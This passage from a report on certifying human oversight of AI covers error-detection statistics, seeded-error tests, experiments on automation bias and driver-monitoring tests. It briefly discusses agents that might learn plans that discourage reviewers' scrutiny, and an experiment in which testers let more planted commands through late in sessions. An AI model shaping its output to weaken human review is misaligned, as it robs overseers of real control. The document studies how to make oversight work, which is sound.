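The sensitivity, *d*′, means that wrong figures look, on average, 2.12 standard deviations more suspicious to these underwriters than correct ones. A value of 0 would mean that they cannot tell wrong figures from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of their threshold for intervening, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. A positive value means that they need somewhat more evidence than a neutral reviewer before they intervene, so they lean slightly towards accepting the software's figure.

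The same sensitivity can produce very different results, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | *d*′ | *c* | Detection rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to intervene | 2.12 | −0.50 | 94% | 29% |
| Neutral | 2.12 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| The underwriters in the example | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80% | 10% |
| Slow to intervene | 2.12 | 1.00 | 52% | 2% |

A lender can use the two measures to choose a remedy. If *d*′ is low, the underwriters may need clearer documents on the screen, more time or better training. If *d*′ and *c* are both high, they can recognise wrong figures but hesitate to act, perhaps because they have to write a report for every override. A shorter report might then help, but more training would do little.

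Benk and Miller found such a threshold change in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some received no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in *d*′. But participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, and their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. The exploration tools alone did not significantly change *c*.

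That experiment shows that a test reporting only accuracy can miss an effect of the interface on the kinds of mistakes people make. The result does not predict how underwriters would behave, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and a "hit" meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI's mistake.

The pass mark should still use *H* and *F*, because errors affect borrowers and lenders directly, and two teams with the same *d*′ can leave very different numbers of wrong loan decisions. The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally among wrong and correct figures, which may not hold if some errors are obvious and others invisible. They also don't work if a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent. A common correction, which OECS describes, subtracts half a case. If underwriters catch all 29 errors, the tester calculates *d*′ with 28.5 / 29, or 98.3 per cent.

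### How many seeded errors are enough

A good score on a few cases may be luck. Suppose that the pass mark is a detection rate of at least 90 per cent and that the tester wants 95 per cent confidence, so that a team exactly at 90 per cent would get through at most one time in 20. If the team's true rate is *h*, and it is equally likely to catch each error, the probability that it catches all *k* errors is *h*^*k*. For a team at 90 per cent, that probability is

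0.90²⁸ = 0.052 with 28 errors, and

0.90²⁹ = 0.047 with 29.

The smallest sufficient test therefore has 29 seeded errors and allows no misses. A test that allows one miss needs 46. Lijo uses the same reasoning to calculate how many AI drafts someone has to check without finding a mistake before others can stop checking them.

Good teams are more likely to fail the shortest test than the longer ones. The table shows how often teams with higher true detection rates would pass each test when all the tests meet the same standard of proof.

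| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | A team that catches 95% passes | A team that catches 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% of the time | 56% of the time |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% | 93% |

A lender whose underwriters catch 98 per cent of errors would fail the shortest test, which has 29 cases, almost half the time, so it has good reason to pay for a longer one. The scheme also needs a rule on retakes. A team that catches 90 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 29-case test on a single attempt, but about a 21 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The certificate should state how many attempts the client made.

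Ordinary records provide far less evidence. If an auditor takes 500 files from a system with a 1 per cent error rate, they will contain about five wrong figures. Even if the underwriters caught all five, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result, at the same 95 per cent confidence, is

0.05^(1/5) = 0.55.

Catching five out of five errors supports only the claim that the underwriters catch at least about 55 per cent of errors. To collect 29 natural errors, the auditor would need about 2,900 files and would have to work out the correct income for each.

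The false-override rate, *F*, is easier to measure because most files are correct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *F* is no more than 3 per cent, the tester needs 99 correct files with no false overrides, or more files if some occur. To count the false overrides in a month of ordinary work, the tester has to recheck only the figures that the underwriters changed. The tester can calculate the number of correct files from an estimate of the software's error rate.

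### Whether review leaves fewer errors

Even reviewers who catch most errors can make the overall result worse. Suppose that the software makes 10,000 decisions about income, of which 200 are wrong. The underwriters have a detection rate of 70 per cent and a false-override rate of 5 per cent. They miss

200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 errors,

and they change

9,800 × 0.05 = 490 correct figures.

If every false override produces a wrong decision, the underwriters corrected 140 errors and added 490. That leaves 550 wrong decisions after review, compared with 200 if the lender had accepted the software's figures.

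Let *p* be the software's error rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*H* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*).

With *H* at 70 per cent and *p* at 2 per cent, *F* must be below 1.43 per cent. The table compares several teams on the same 10,000 decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| *H* = 70%, *F* = 5% | 60 | 490 | 550 |
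| *H* = 90%, *F* = 2% | 20 | 196 | 216 |
| *H* = 70%, *F* = 1% | 60 | 98 | 158 |

The team in the third row would pass a test that only required 90 per cent detection, yet it leaves more errors than the software does without review. The last team would fail that test but improves the result. A pass mark therefore needs a comparison with the AI alone, as well as limits on both rates. This fits the definition from the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), under which effective oversight has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

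The comparison changes when the software improves. If a new version gets only 50 of 10,000 figures wrong, underwriters who still catch 70 per cent correct 35 errors, and their false-override rate must be below 0.35 per cent to do more good than harm. An arrangement that was useful with the old version can therefore become harmful even if the underwriters work exactly as before, which is another reason to repeat the test after a major update.

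The assumption that every false override leads to a wrong decision is strict, because underwriters may reject a correct figure, investigate further and return to the same number. If a second underwriter reversed 80 per cent of the false overrides in the first example, 98 would remain. Adding the 60 missed errors gives 158 wrong decisions, so review would reduce errors after all. The tester should follow each file to its final decision instead of counting every change as a mistake.

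Errors also differ in their consequences. Suppose that each of the 140 errors the first team caught would have led to an unaffordable loan, whereas a false override only reduced how much someone could borrow. The lender might reasonably decide that one catch is worth several false overrides. But it has to set this weight before the test, and it should count other people's losses as well as its own.

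Review takes time as well. Lijo argues that anyone who claims an AI tool saves time should also report the errors it lets through, and calculates how serious an error must be before the errors outweigh the time saved. The same calculation works for human review. If the team in the last row spends four minutes on each of 10,000 files, it uses 40,000 minutes to avoid 42 wrong decisions (200 − 158), or about 16 hours for each. The lender can then decide whether avoiding a wrong decision is worth 16 hours of work.

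### Objections to performance testing

Pistillo and colleagues accept that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people may behave differently when they suspect a test. The tester can reduce this effect by spreading cases over weeks and making them look ordinary, but underwriters may still recognise an invented applicant and warn their colleagues. It would be prudent to treat the measured rate as an upper estimate, so that, as with observation, a failed test counts as stronger evidence than a passed one.

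If the lender seeds test cases permanently, this problem becomes partly an advantage, because underwriters who know that any case might be a test make the extra care part of their normal oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends exposing reviewers to seeded faults so that they keep exercising their checks. The certificate would then have to depend on the lender continuing the programme, since results obtained with seeding are weak evidence of how well underwriters catch errors without it.

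Rare and novel errors are a more serious difficulty, because the tester can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and the next model may fail in a new way. Lijo planned to compare his planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that drafted the briefs made none in 140 of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that its types of error may not match those in real papers.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because even a thousand planted digit errors wouldn't show whether underwriters notice a missing second job. Instead of inventing every case, the tester can take some from past complaints and from failures of similar software elsewhere, and an outside expert can add a few that neither the lender nor the vendor has seen. When a real error comes to light later, the lender can check whether an underwriter reviewed it and compare the results with the test. If the underwriters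 caught 90 per cent of the planted errors but only four of the next ten real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy.

In some fields, experts disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that an AI system cannot satisfy them all at once. A reviewer of job applications may override a shortlist that is fair by one definition and unfair by another. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory still applies to unfair outputs if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. The test then measures how well reviewers apply that standard, so the certificate has to state which standard was used.

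Testers could also treat a case as partly an error. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) provides formulas for hits and false alarms when a signal is present only to some degree. For example, if three of five experts consider a shortlist unfair, the tester could treat it as 0.6 of an error. A reviewer who objects would then score 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. This keeps information that a majority vote would discard, but the result still depends on who sits on the panel. For a certificate that many people must understand, it may be simpler to seed only clear violations and report separately how reviewers handle disputed cases.

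The sample sizes above also assume that all the errors provide independent evidence. They do not if the same underwriter sees several of them, because a careless person is likely to miss more than one. Lijo therefore recommends that analysts group results by worker. A common rule of thumb divides the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If 12 underwriters see five errors each and *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so 60 errors provide about as much evidence as 33 independent ones. Testing more underwriters with fewer errors each helps more than giving the same few people a longer test.

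An average can also hide a weak reviewer. If ten underwriters each catch 98 per cent of errors and two each catch 40 per cent, the team's rate is about 88 per cent. A borrower whose file goes to one of the two has much less protection than that figure suggests. But five cases are too few to judge a person, since an underwriter who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of five. The tester should look for large differences and give those underwriters more cases before drawing conclusions.

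Scheme owners are most likely to object to the cost of seeding errors. If each seeded case takes an hour and a half to prepare, including the two independent calculations, a test with 61 errors needs about 92 hours of preparation. To find as many natural errors at a rate of 1 per cent, an auditor would have to recheck 6,100 files, which takes 508 hours at five minutes each. Seeding therefore takes more time than a checklist but less than waiting for errors to occur. A scheme can save money by checking documents and the override first, since a lender whose override does not work fails before the seeded test is needed. For a low-risk system, the scheme could stop after those checks if the certificate claims only what they cover.

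Finally, Langer and colleagues warn that results may be hard to transfer from one workplace to another. A second branch of the lender may use the same software but have more self-employed applicants and fewer experienced underwriters. The scheme owner can spread part of the cost by maintaining a shared set of cases for all its clients, but each client's own reviewers must work through them, along with some cases from their own files. For a lender with 40 branches, the tester could draw branches at random and include underwriters from each one. The shared cases also need to be replaced regularly, because an underwriter who changes employers may recognise a payslip from the last test.

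## What controlled experiments show about human oversight

A seeded test shows how well one client's reviewers perform. Scheme owners often prefer to require measures that are cheaper to check, such as training, warnings or explanations of the AI's output. An assessor who gives credit for such a measure assumes that it helps reviewers catch errors. Controlled experiments can test this assumption by comparing people who work with the measure to people who work without it. Ideally, the experimenters assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups do not differ systematically in other ways.

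### Professionals who rejected good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both systems explained their recommendations by grading each applicant on each characteristic.

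The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore knew how well each participant's choices turned out, and paid participants accordingly.

| Group | Repaid on a loan of 100, applicant chosen | Same, applicant recommended | Correct sums, applicant chosen | Same, applicant recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
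| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Participants who decided alone did no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their results. Participants would have earned more by following the advice, although the AI's advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test the AI on separate applicants. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

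A log with so many rejections could impress an auditor, but participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The generic AI's effect on women is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports discrimination against women, but the results chapter of the longer report describes a weaker preference for women overall, with a bias against them among male participants.

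In the experiment, how much participants said they had relied on the AI was also not significantly related to how often they followed it. Auditors therefore have reason to distrust questionnaires, and a scheme should give no credit for a survey in which reviewers report that they think critically about the AI's output.

Participants saw six characteristics of each applicant but no evidence such as a payslip, so they could not establish the right answer. The experiment therefore does not show how well professionals detect errors they can check. In later interviews, 13 participants asked for feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Both requests are sensible, but the experiment tested neither measure.

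### Whether review beats the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

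A scheme owner could quote the positive figure truthfully and still mislead a buyer, who needs to know how the combination of person and AI compares with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

In one research team's experiments, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another. The interface was the same in both tasks, and the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. People who classified images of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest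 that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

These experiments are now a poor guide to performance because the AI systems they used are several generations old. Their results also varied too much for the average to reliably predict what will happen in any one workplace. But comparing people's accuracy with the software's is still useful. If underwriters tested without the software are less accurate than the software, an assessor has good reason to suspect that their review does more harm than good, unless they catch rare errors with especially serious consequences.

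Berger, Burton and colleagues think the average is too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, version dated August 2026), they re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

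Where people received explanations but no such feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but its uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The result is a good reason to test feedback at the lender, for example by showing underwriters the right answers to seeded cases. It is not yet a reason to count feedback in the lender's favor.

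Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the conditions under which a combination beats both its members. To beat the AI, review must correct more errors than it adds, as in the lender's case. To beat the person as well, the final decisions must satisfy

P(person wrong at first, final decision right) > P(person right at first, final decision wrong).

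An assessor can check the second condition only if the software records the underwriter's own figure before showing its proposal. The assessor can then tell, for each missed error, whether the underwriter had the right figure and gave it up after seeing the proposal or was wrong from the start.

In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. They also found that people and AI together could outperform either alone despite automation bias, provided they tended to make different errors. Evidence of automation bias therefore doesn't show that a review process is useless.

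### Training and experience

Schemes commonly require reviewers to take a course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, examined how well physicians with such training resist wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then diagnosed six fictitious cases, for which they could consult ChatGPT. Half saw error-free suggestions, and the others saw suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

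The physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, gives the averages as 73.3 per cent and 84.9 per cent. Its conclusion that automation bias "isn't an education problem" goes too far. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, states that every participant had to complete the training. The trial therefore gives no estimate of what the course added, because an untrained group might have done much worse. It does show that trained physicians can still be misled, so a certifier should not accept a training record in place of a test.

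The benefit of professional experience seems clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group therefore gave a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

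*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation of breast-cancer decisions, reports a similar result. The odds of automation bias among more senior trainee doctors were 0.09 times those among junior ones. This estimate is very uncertain because the study had only 20 trainees. Researchers also cannot assign seniority at random, so senior doctors may differ in more than their years of practice. These results support requiring experienced underwriters to review difficult files, but they do not justify assuming that the underwriters will catch the errors.

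### Warnings and ratings

A warning is cheap and easy to audit, and experiments suggest it helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which a total of 616 people classified images of tissue samples. Some read a message about the risk of AI error before they started. In most groups, participants worked through 60 cases with a biased AI and then 25 without it, so the researchers could see whether they had adopted its bias. Those who had read the warning adopted less of it.

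The task was simple and participants had just read the message, whereas an underwriter who clicked through the same warning a year ago may no longer notice it. The benefit could also come from general distrust of the software, which would show up in the false-override rate.

Other results are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These users still followed it as often as other users followed the fair AI. But all of them received this warning, so the experiment does not show how they would have behaved without it.

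A warning about a particular case may be more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from the judgements of three other AI models. This group scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians.

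The trial is good evidence for the whole package but does not show which part worked. The traffic light gave physicians a second opinion from other models as well as a reminder to be careful, so a certifier should not use this trial to justify credit for a fixed banner such as "AI can make mistakes". If the lender adopted a traffic light, its assessor would need to seed errors in files that the light marks green, because underwriters may stop checking those files.

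### Explanations, confidence displays and deciding first

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed the combined performance of humans and AI. Opposite effects may cancel out in this average. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarises earlier research, reports that contrastive explanations (why the AI gave this answer instead of another) reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. At the lender, such explanations might therefore raise both the detection rate and the false-override rate. In research on disinformation, written explanations improved non-experts' accuracy but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

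This matters because people may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that this underreliance is the more common problem, though much depends on context. The bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany fit that pattern. A scheme that rewards every measure meant to make reviewers more sceptical could make such a workplace worse.

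Repeated use of an algorithm does not necessarily teach people when to disregard it. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also cites cases where oversight worked, including British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

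Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, this can reduce overreliance because it makes people analyse the case themselves. The lender could require underwriters to enter an income before the software reveals its figure. The scheme would have to test that the software withholds the figure until then, and that underwriters enter an income they have calculated, not a placeholder.

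This evidence does not cover forced delays, such as an "accept" button that stays grey for 30 seconds. Like any minimum review time, a forced delay should earn no credit unless a test shows that underwriters catch more errors with it.

### Second reviewers and workload limits

A second reviewer can help if the two people make different mistakes. The best positive result comes from a related method, combining separate judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models made more accurate diagnoses than people or AI alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. This is weaker evidence for using a second underwriter who sees that a colleague has already approved the figure.

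The rule for disagreements is just as important. The invented team described earlier catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct figures. The software makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. The table assumes that two underwriters with these rates work independently, that each is equally likely to catch any error, and that every false override produces a wrong decision.

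| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underwriter | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| Two, either can override | 18 | 195 | 213 |
| Two, both must agree to override | 102 | 1 | 103 |

When either of two reviewers can override the software, they catch the most errors, but more decisions end up wrong than with one reviewer or none. Requiring both to agree before overriding produces the fewest wrong decisions, but it lets through more than half of the software's errors, which may be unacceptable if those are the more serious kind. A scheme that requires only "a second review" leaves the client to choose between these outcomes, perhaps without noticing.

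The evidence on workload is more suggestive than conclusive. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not compare different workloads, so they cannot show where a limit should lie. An assessor can still refuse to certify a caseload that simple arithmetic shows to be impossible. The lender could set a more precise limit by seeding the same kinds of error early and late in shifts of different lengths.

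### Approving an agent's actions

People who oversee an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in a row while trying to do their own work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. In their account, as the agent does more, its user practises less and loses track of what is happening, and so becomes less able to step in. This is a position paper that reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own.

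Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of varying strength. In a study that Passi co-wrote, experienced software developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts can obviously let errors through, but they do not show that the developers used to review more carefully. Research on doctors who perform colonoscopies is more relevant to the claim about lost skill. However, it was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed, and the doctors did not supervise an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain measurements of people who wrote essays with AI, a task even less like approving an agent's actions.

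Mitchell and colleagues also predict a "potential" feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, agents could learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible, but a certifier should treat it as a risk to monitor, not an established effect.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers rejected fewer of them later in a session. This is more direct evidence, and it supports a limit on consecutive approvals. The experiment does not show a lasting loss of skill, and people who complete long sessions may differ from those who stop early. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to measure how well people find errors unaided, assign some of them at random to supervise agents for several months, and then measure everyone again.

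Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. The findings of Berger and colleagues suggest that people may also need to learn the right answers in order to adapt, but someone who approves a harmful action may never hear about its consequences.

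The paper's recommendations include letting users review related actions together, rotating staff, enforcing breaks and planting known errors. It labels some of its other ideas as new proposals, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Auditors can use these as things to try. For instance, before a scheme grants credit for batch review, it should plant harmful actions both in batches and among individual requests, and compare how many of those actions users reject in each case.

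### When published results are enough

Published experiments are often enough to refuse credit for a scheme's claim. For example, a scheme owner's general claim that trained reviewers need no testing is refuted by one sound trial in which trained physicians followed wrong advice. Positive results are harder to transfer, because a measure that works for radiologists may fail for underwriters. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* acknowledges this problem even within medical imaging, since its evidence on automation bias comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology, not ultrasound.

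A certifier can reasonably rely on an experiment that found a measure effective when choosing which measures to require, if the reviewers, task, type of error and design of the measure are similar. The experiment should also have counted false overrides. I would accept a claim that oversight works at a particular client only if it had been tested there. Walter (2023) proposes a similar rule for policy, that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

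The table applies this approach to the lender.

| Requirement | Credit without a local test | Useful local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Course on AI | As a supporting condition only | Underwriters who have taken the course and those still waiting for it |
| General warning | A little, if it appears during the work | Detection in the first week and three months later |
| Explanation or confidence display | None | The same files with and without it |
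| Own decision before the AI's answer | Some, if the software enforces it | Underwriters' first figures and their final ones |
| Second reviewer | None until the scheme fixes the rule for disagreements | Reviewers who can see the earlier decision and reviewers who cannot |
| Workload limit | Enough to exclude impossible caseloads | Seeded errors early and late in a shift |

Such comparisons need more cases than a simple pass mark. Suppose that a new screen raises the detection rate from 70 to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about

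(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² = 290

seeded errors with each screen, or 580 in total. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent would need only about 36 with each. A single lender can therefore find out whether its team meets the standard, but often not which of its measures deserves the credit. A scheme owner with 20 clients could answer that question by introducing the new screen at a random half of them and combining their results, although it would need more cases in total if performance varied greatly between lenders.

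## Independent tests of human supervision in cars, airports and medical devices

A driver whose car steers itself, an airport screener at an X-ray machine and a nurse with an infusion pump all have to notice when something goes wrong and act in time. In each field, an outside body already sets or runs performance tests. The tests differ in who runs them and whether they examine the person, the equipment or both.

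| Test | Who runs it | What counts as a pass | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safeguard ratings for cars | An institute that insurers fund | Few enough demerit points | Bad publicity |
| UN approval of assisted driving | The carmaker and the approval authority | Warnings within time limits, plus other requirements | No approval |
| Fictional threats in airport X-ray images | Software in the machine | A detection rate, usually secret | Usually more training |
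| User tests of medical devices | The manufacturer; a regulator reviews the report | No fixed rate, but no avoidable serious risk | Redesign, or no permission to sell |

### Cars: a tester who pretends not to pay attention

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, rates how well these systems keep drivers involved. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes the procedure in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it.

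In the IIHS tests, a driver acts out lapses of attention on a straight road. In one test, the driver faces forward but looks down at the centre of the steering wheel. In another, the driver holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. The driver also tries to fool the system by covering its camera with foil, hiding behind cheesecloth or strapping an ankle weight to the wheel to imitate a hand. IIHS runs almost every test three times and uses the worst result.

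To earn a "good" rating for attention reminders, the car must warn the driver in two ways at once, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add another kind of warning or begin an emergency slowdown. For a "good" rating in emergency procedures, it must start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

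IIHS gives demerit points in seven categories. It rates a total of up to 9 as good, 10 to 29 as acceptable, 30 to 49 as marginal and 50 or more as poor. The table applies these points to four of the systems in IIHS's published ratings.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Other categories | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
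| Lexus Teammate | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 5 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 3 | 73 | Poor |

Ford's system monitors the driver better than GM's but has a worse overall rating because it failed at least three of the six tests of safety features. These tests check, for example, whether the automation works with a seat belt unfastened. Someone who wants to know how well a car monitors its driver therefore needs the category ratings as well as the overall rating, just as a lender needs HITRUST's score on each level.

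In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that one of the first 14 systems rated was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. None was rated good for driver monitoring, and eight were rated poor. In January 2026, IIHS still listed only these 14 systems. Its Tesla ratings are for software from 2023, so they are weak evidence about the company's current system.

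The tests show whether a car notices an inattentive driver, but not whether a real driver would brake for a child after the warning. IIHS also tests only in daylight and good weather, and relies on manufacturers to confirm some functions, including the lockout. A poor rating has no legal effect, but IIHS publishes the ratings to encourage carmakers to improve their safeguards.

### UN Regulation 171: time limits in law

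The United Nations has made similar safeguards a condition of approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Under the original text, which entered into force in September 2024, a driver who looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h must receive responses by these times:

| Seconds after looking away | Latest permitted response |
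|---|---|
| 5 | A warning to look at the road |
| 8 | A stronger warning, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | An instruction to take control immediately |
| 18 | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 170 metres in 5 seconds and 600 metres in 18. The first warning must still come sooner than IIHS requires for a good rating. Separate limits apply to drivers who take their hands off the wheel.

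These limits depend on what a camera can detect. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which someone looks at the road but thinks about something else. In some situations, looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds counts as renewed attention, although carmakers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away.

The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, performs or witnesses the physical tests. It chooses the test settings and the route on public roads. The authority and the carmaker agree on the scenarios for testing the warnings, which gives them more freedom than IIHS's script does. The standard track tests, such as an approach to a stationary car, do not allow the driver to correct the steering, because they measure what the car can do without help.

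The rules on repeating a test can matter as much as the test itself. In the standard track tests, a car passes with two successful runs, and if one of the first two fails, the authority repeats the test once. Suppose that a system fails 20 per cent of the time and that the runs are independent. It would get two successes with a probability of

0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.896,

or about 90 per cent. If the worst of three runs counted, as at IIHS, it would pass only 0.8³ = 51 per cent of the time. The UN rule is not quite that lenient in practice, because the carmaker must also provide evidence of success in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests.

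After approval, the carmaker must report at least once a year how often its cars began a safe stop because the driver did not respond, along with the distance driven and any serious accidents it knows of. An oversight certificate could require similar reports, for example on how often a vendor's software stopped an underwriter who approved figures without opening the documents.

In June 2026 the responsible UN committee adopted a new series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The amendments cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself off highways and while it is not asking for hands on the wheel, and they strengthen driver monitoring. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative had asked in January whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and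 Norway's had raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. That reply does not answer the question. An oversight scheme should have results from its existing clients before it extends its certificate to more autonomous systems.

### An approval under dispute

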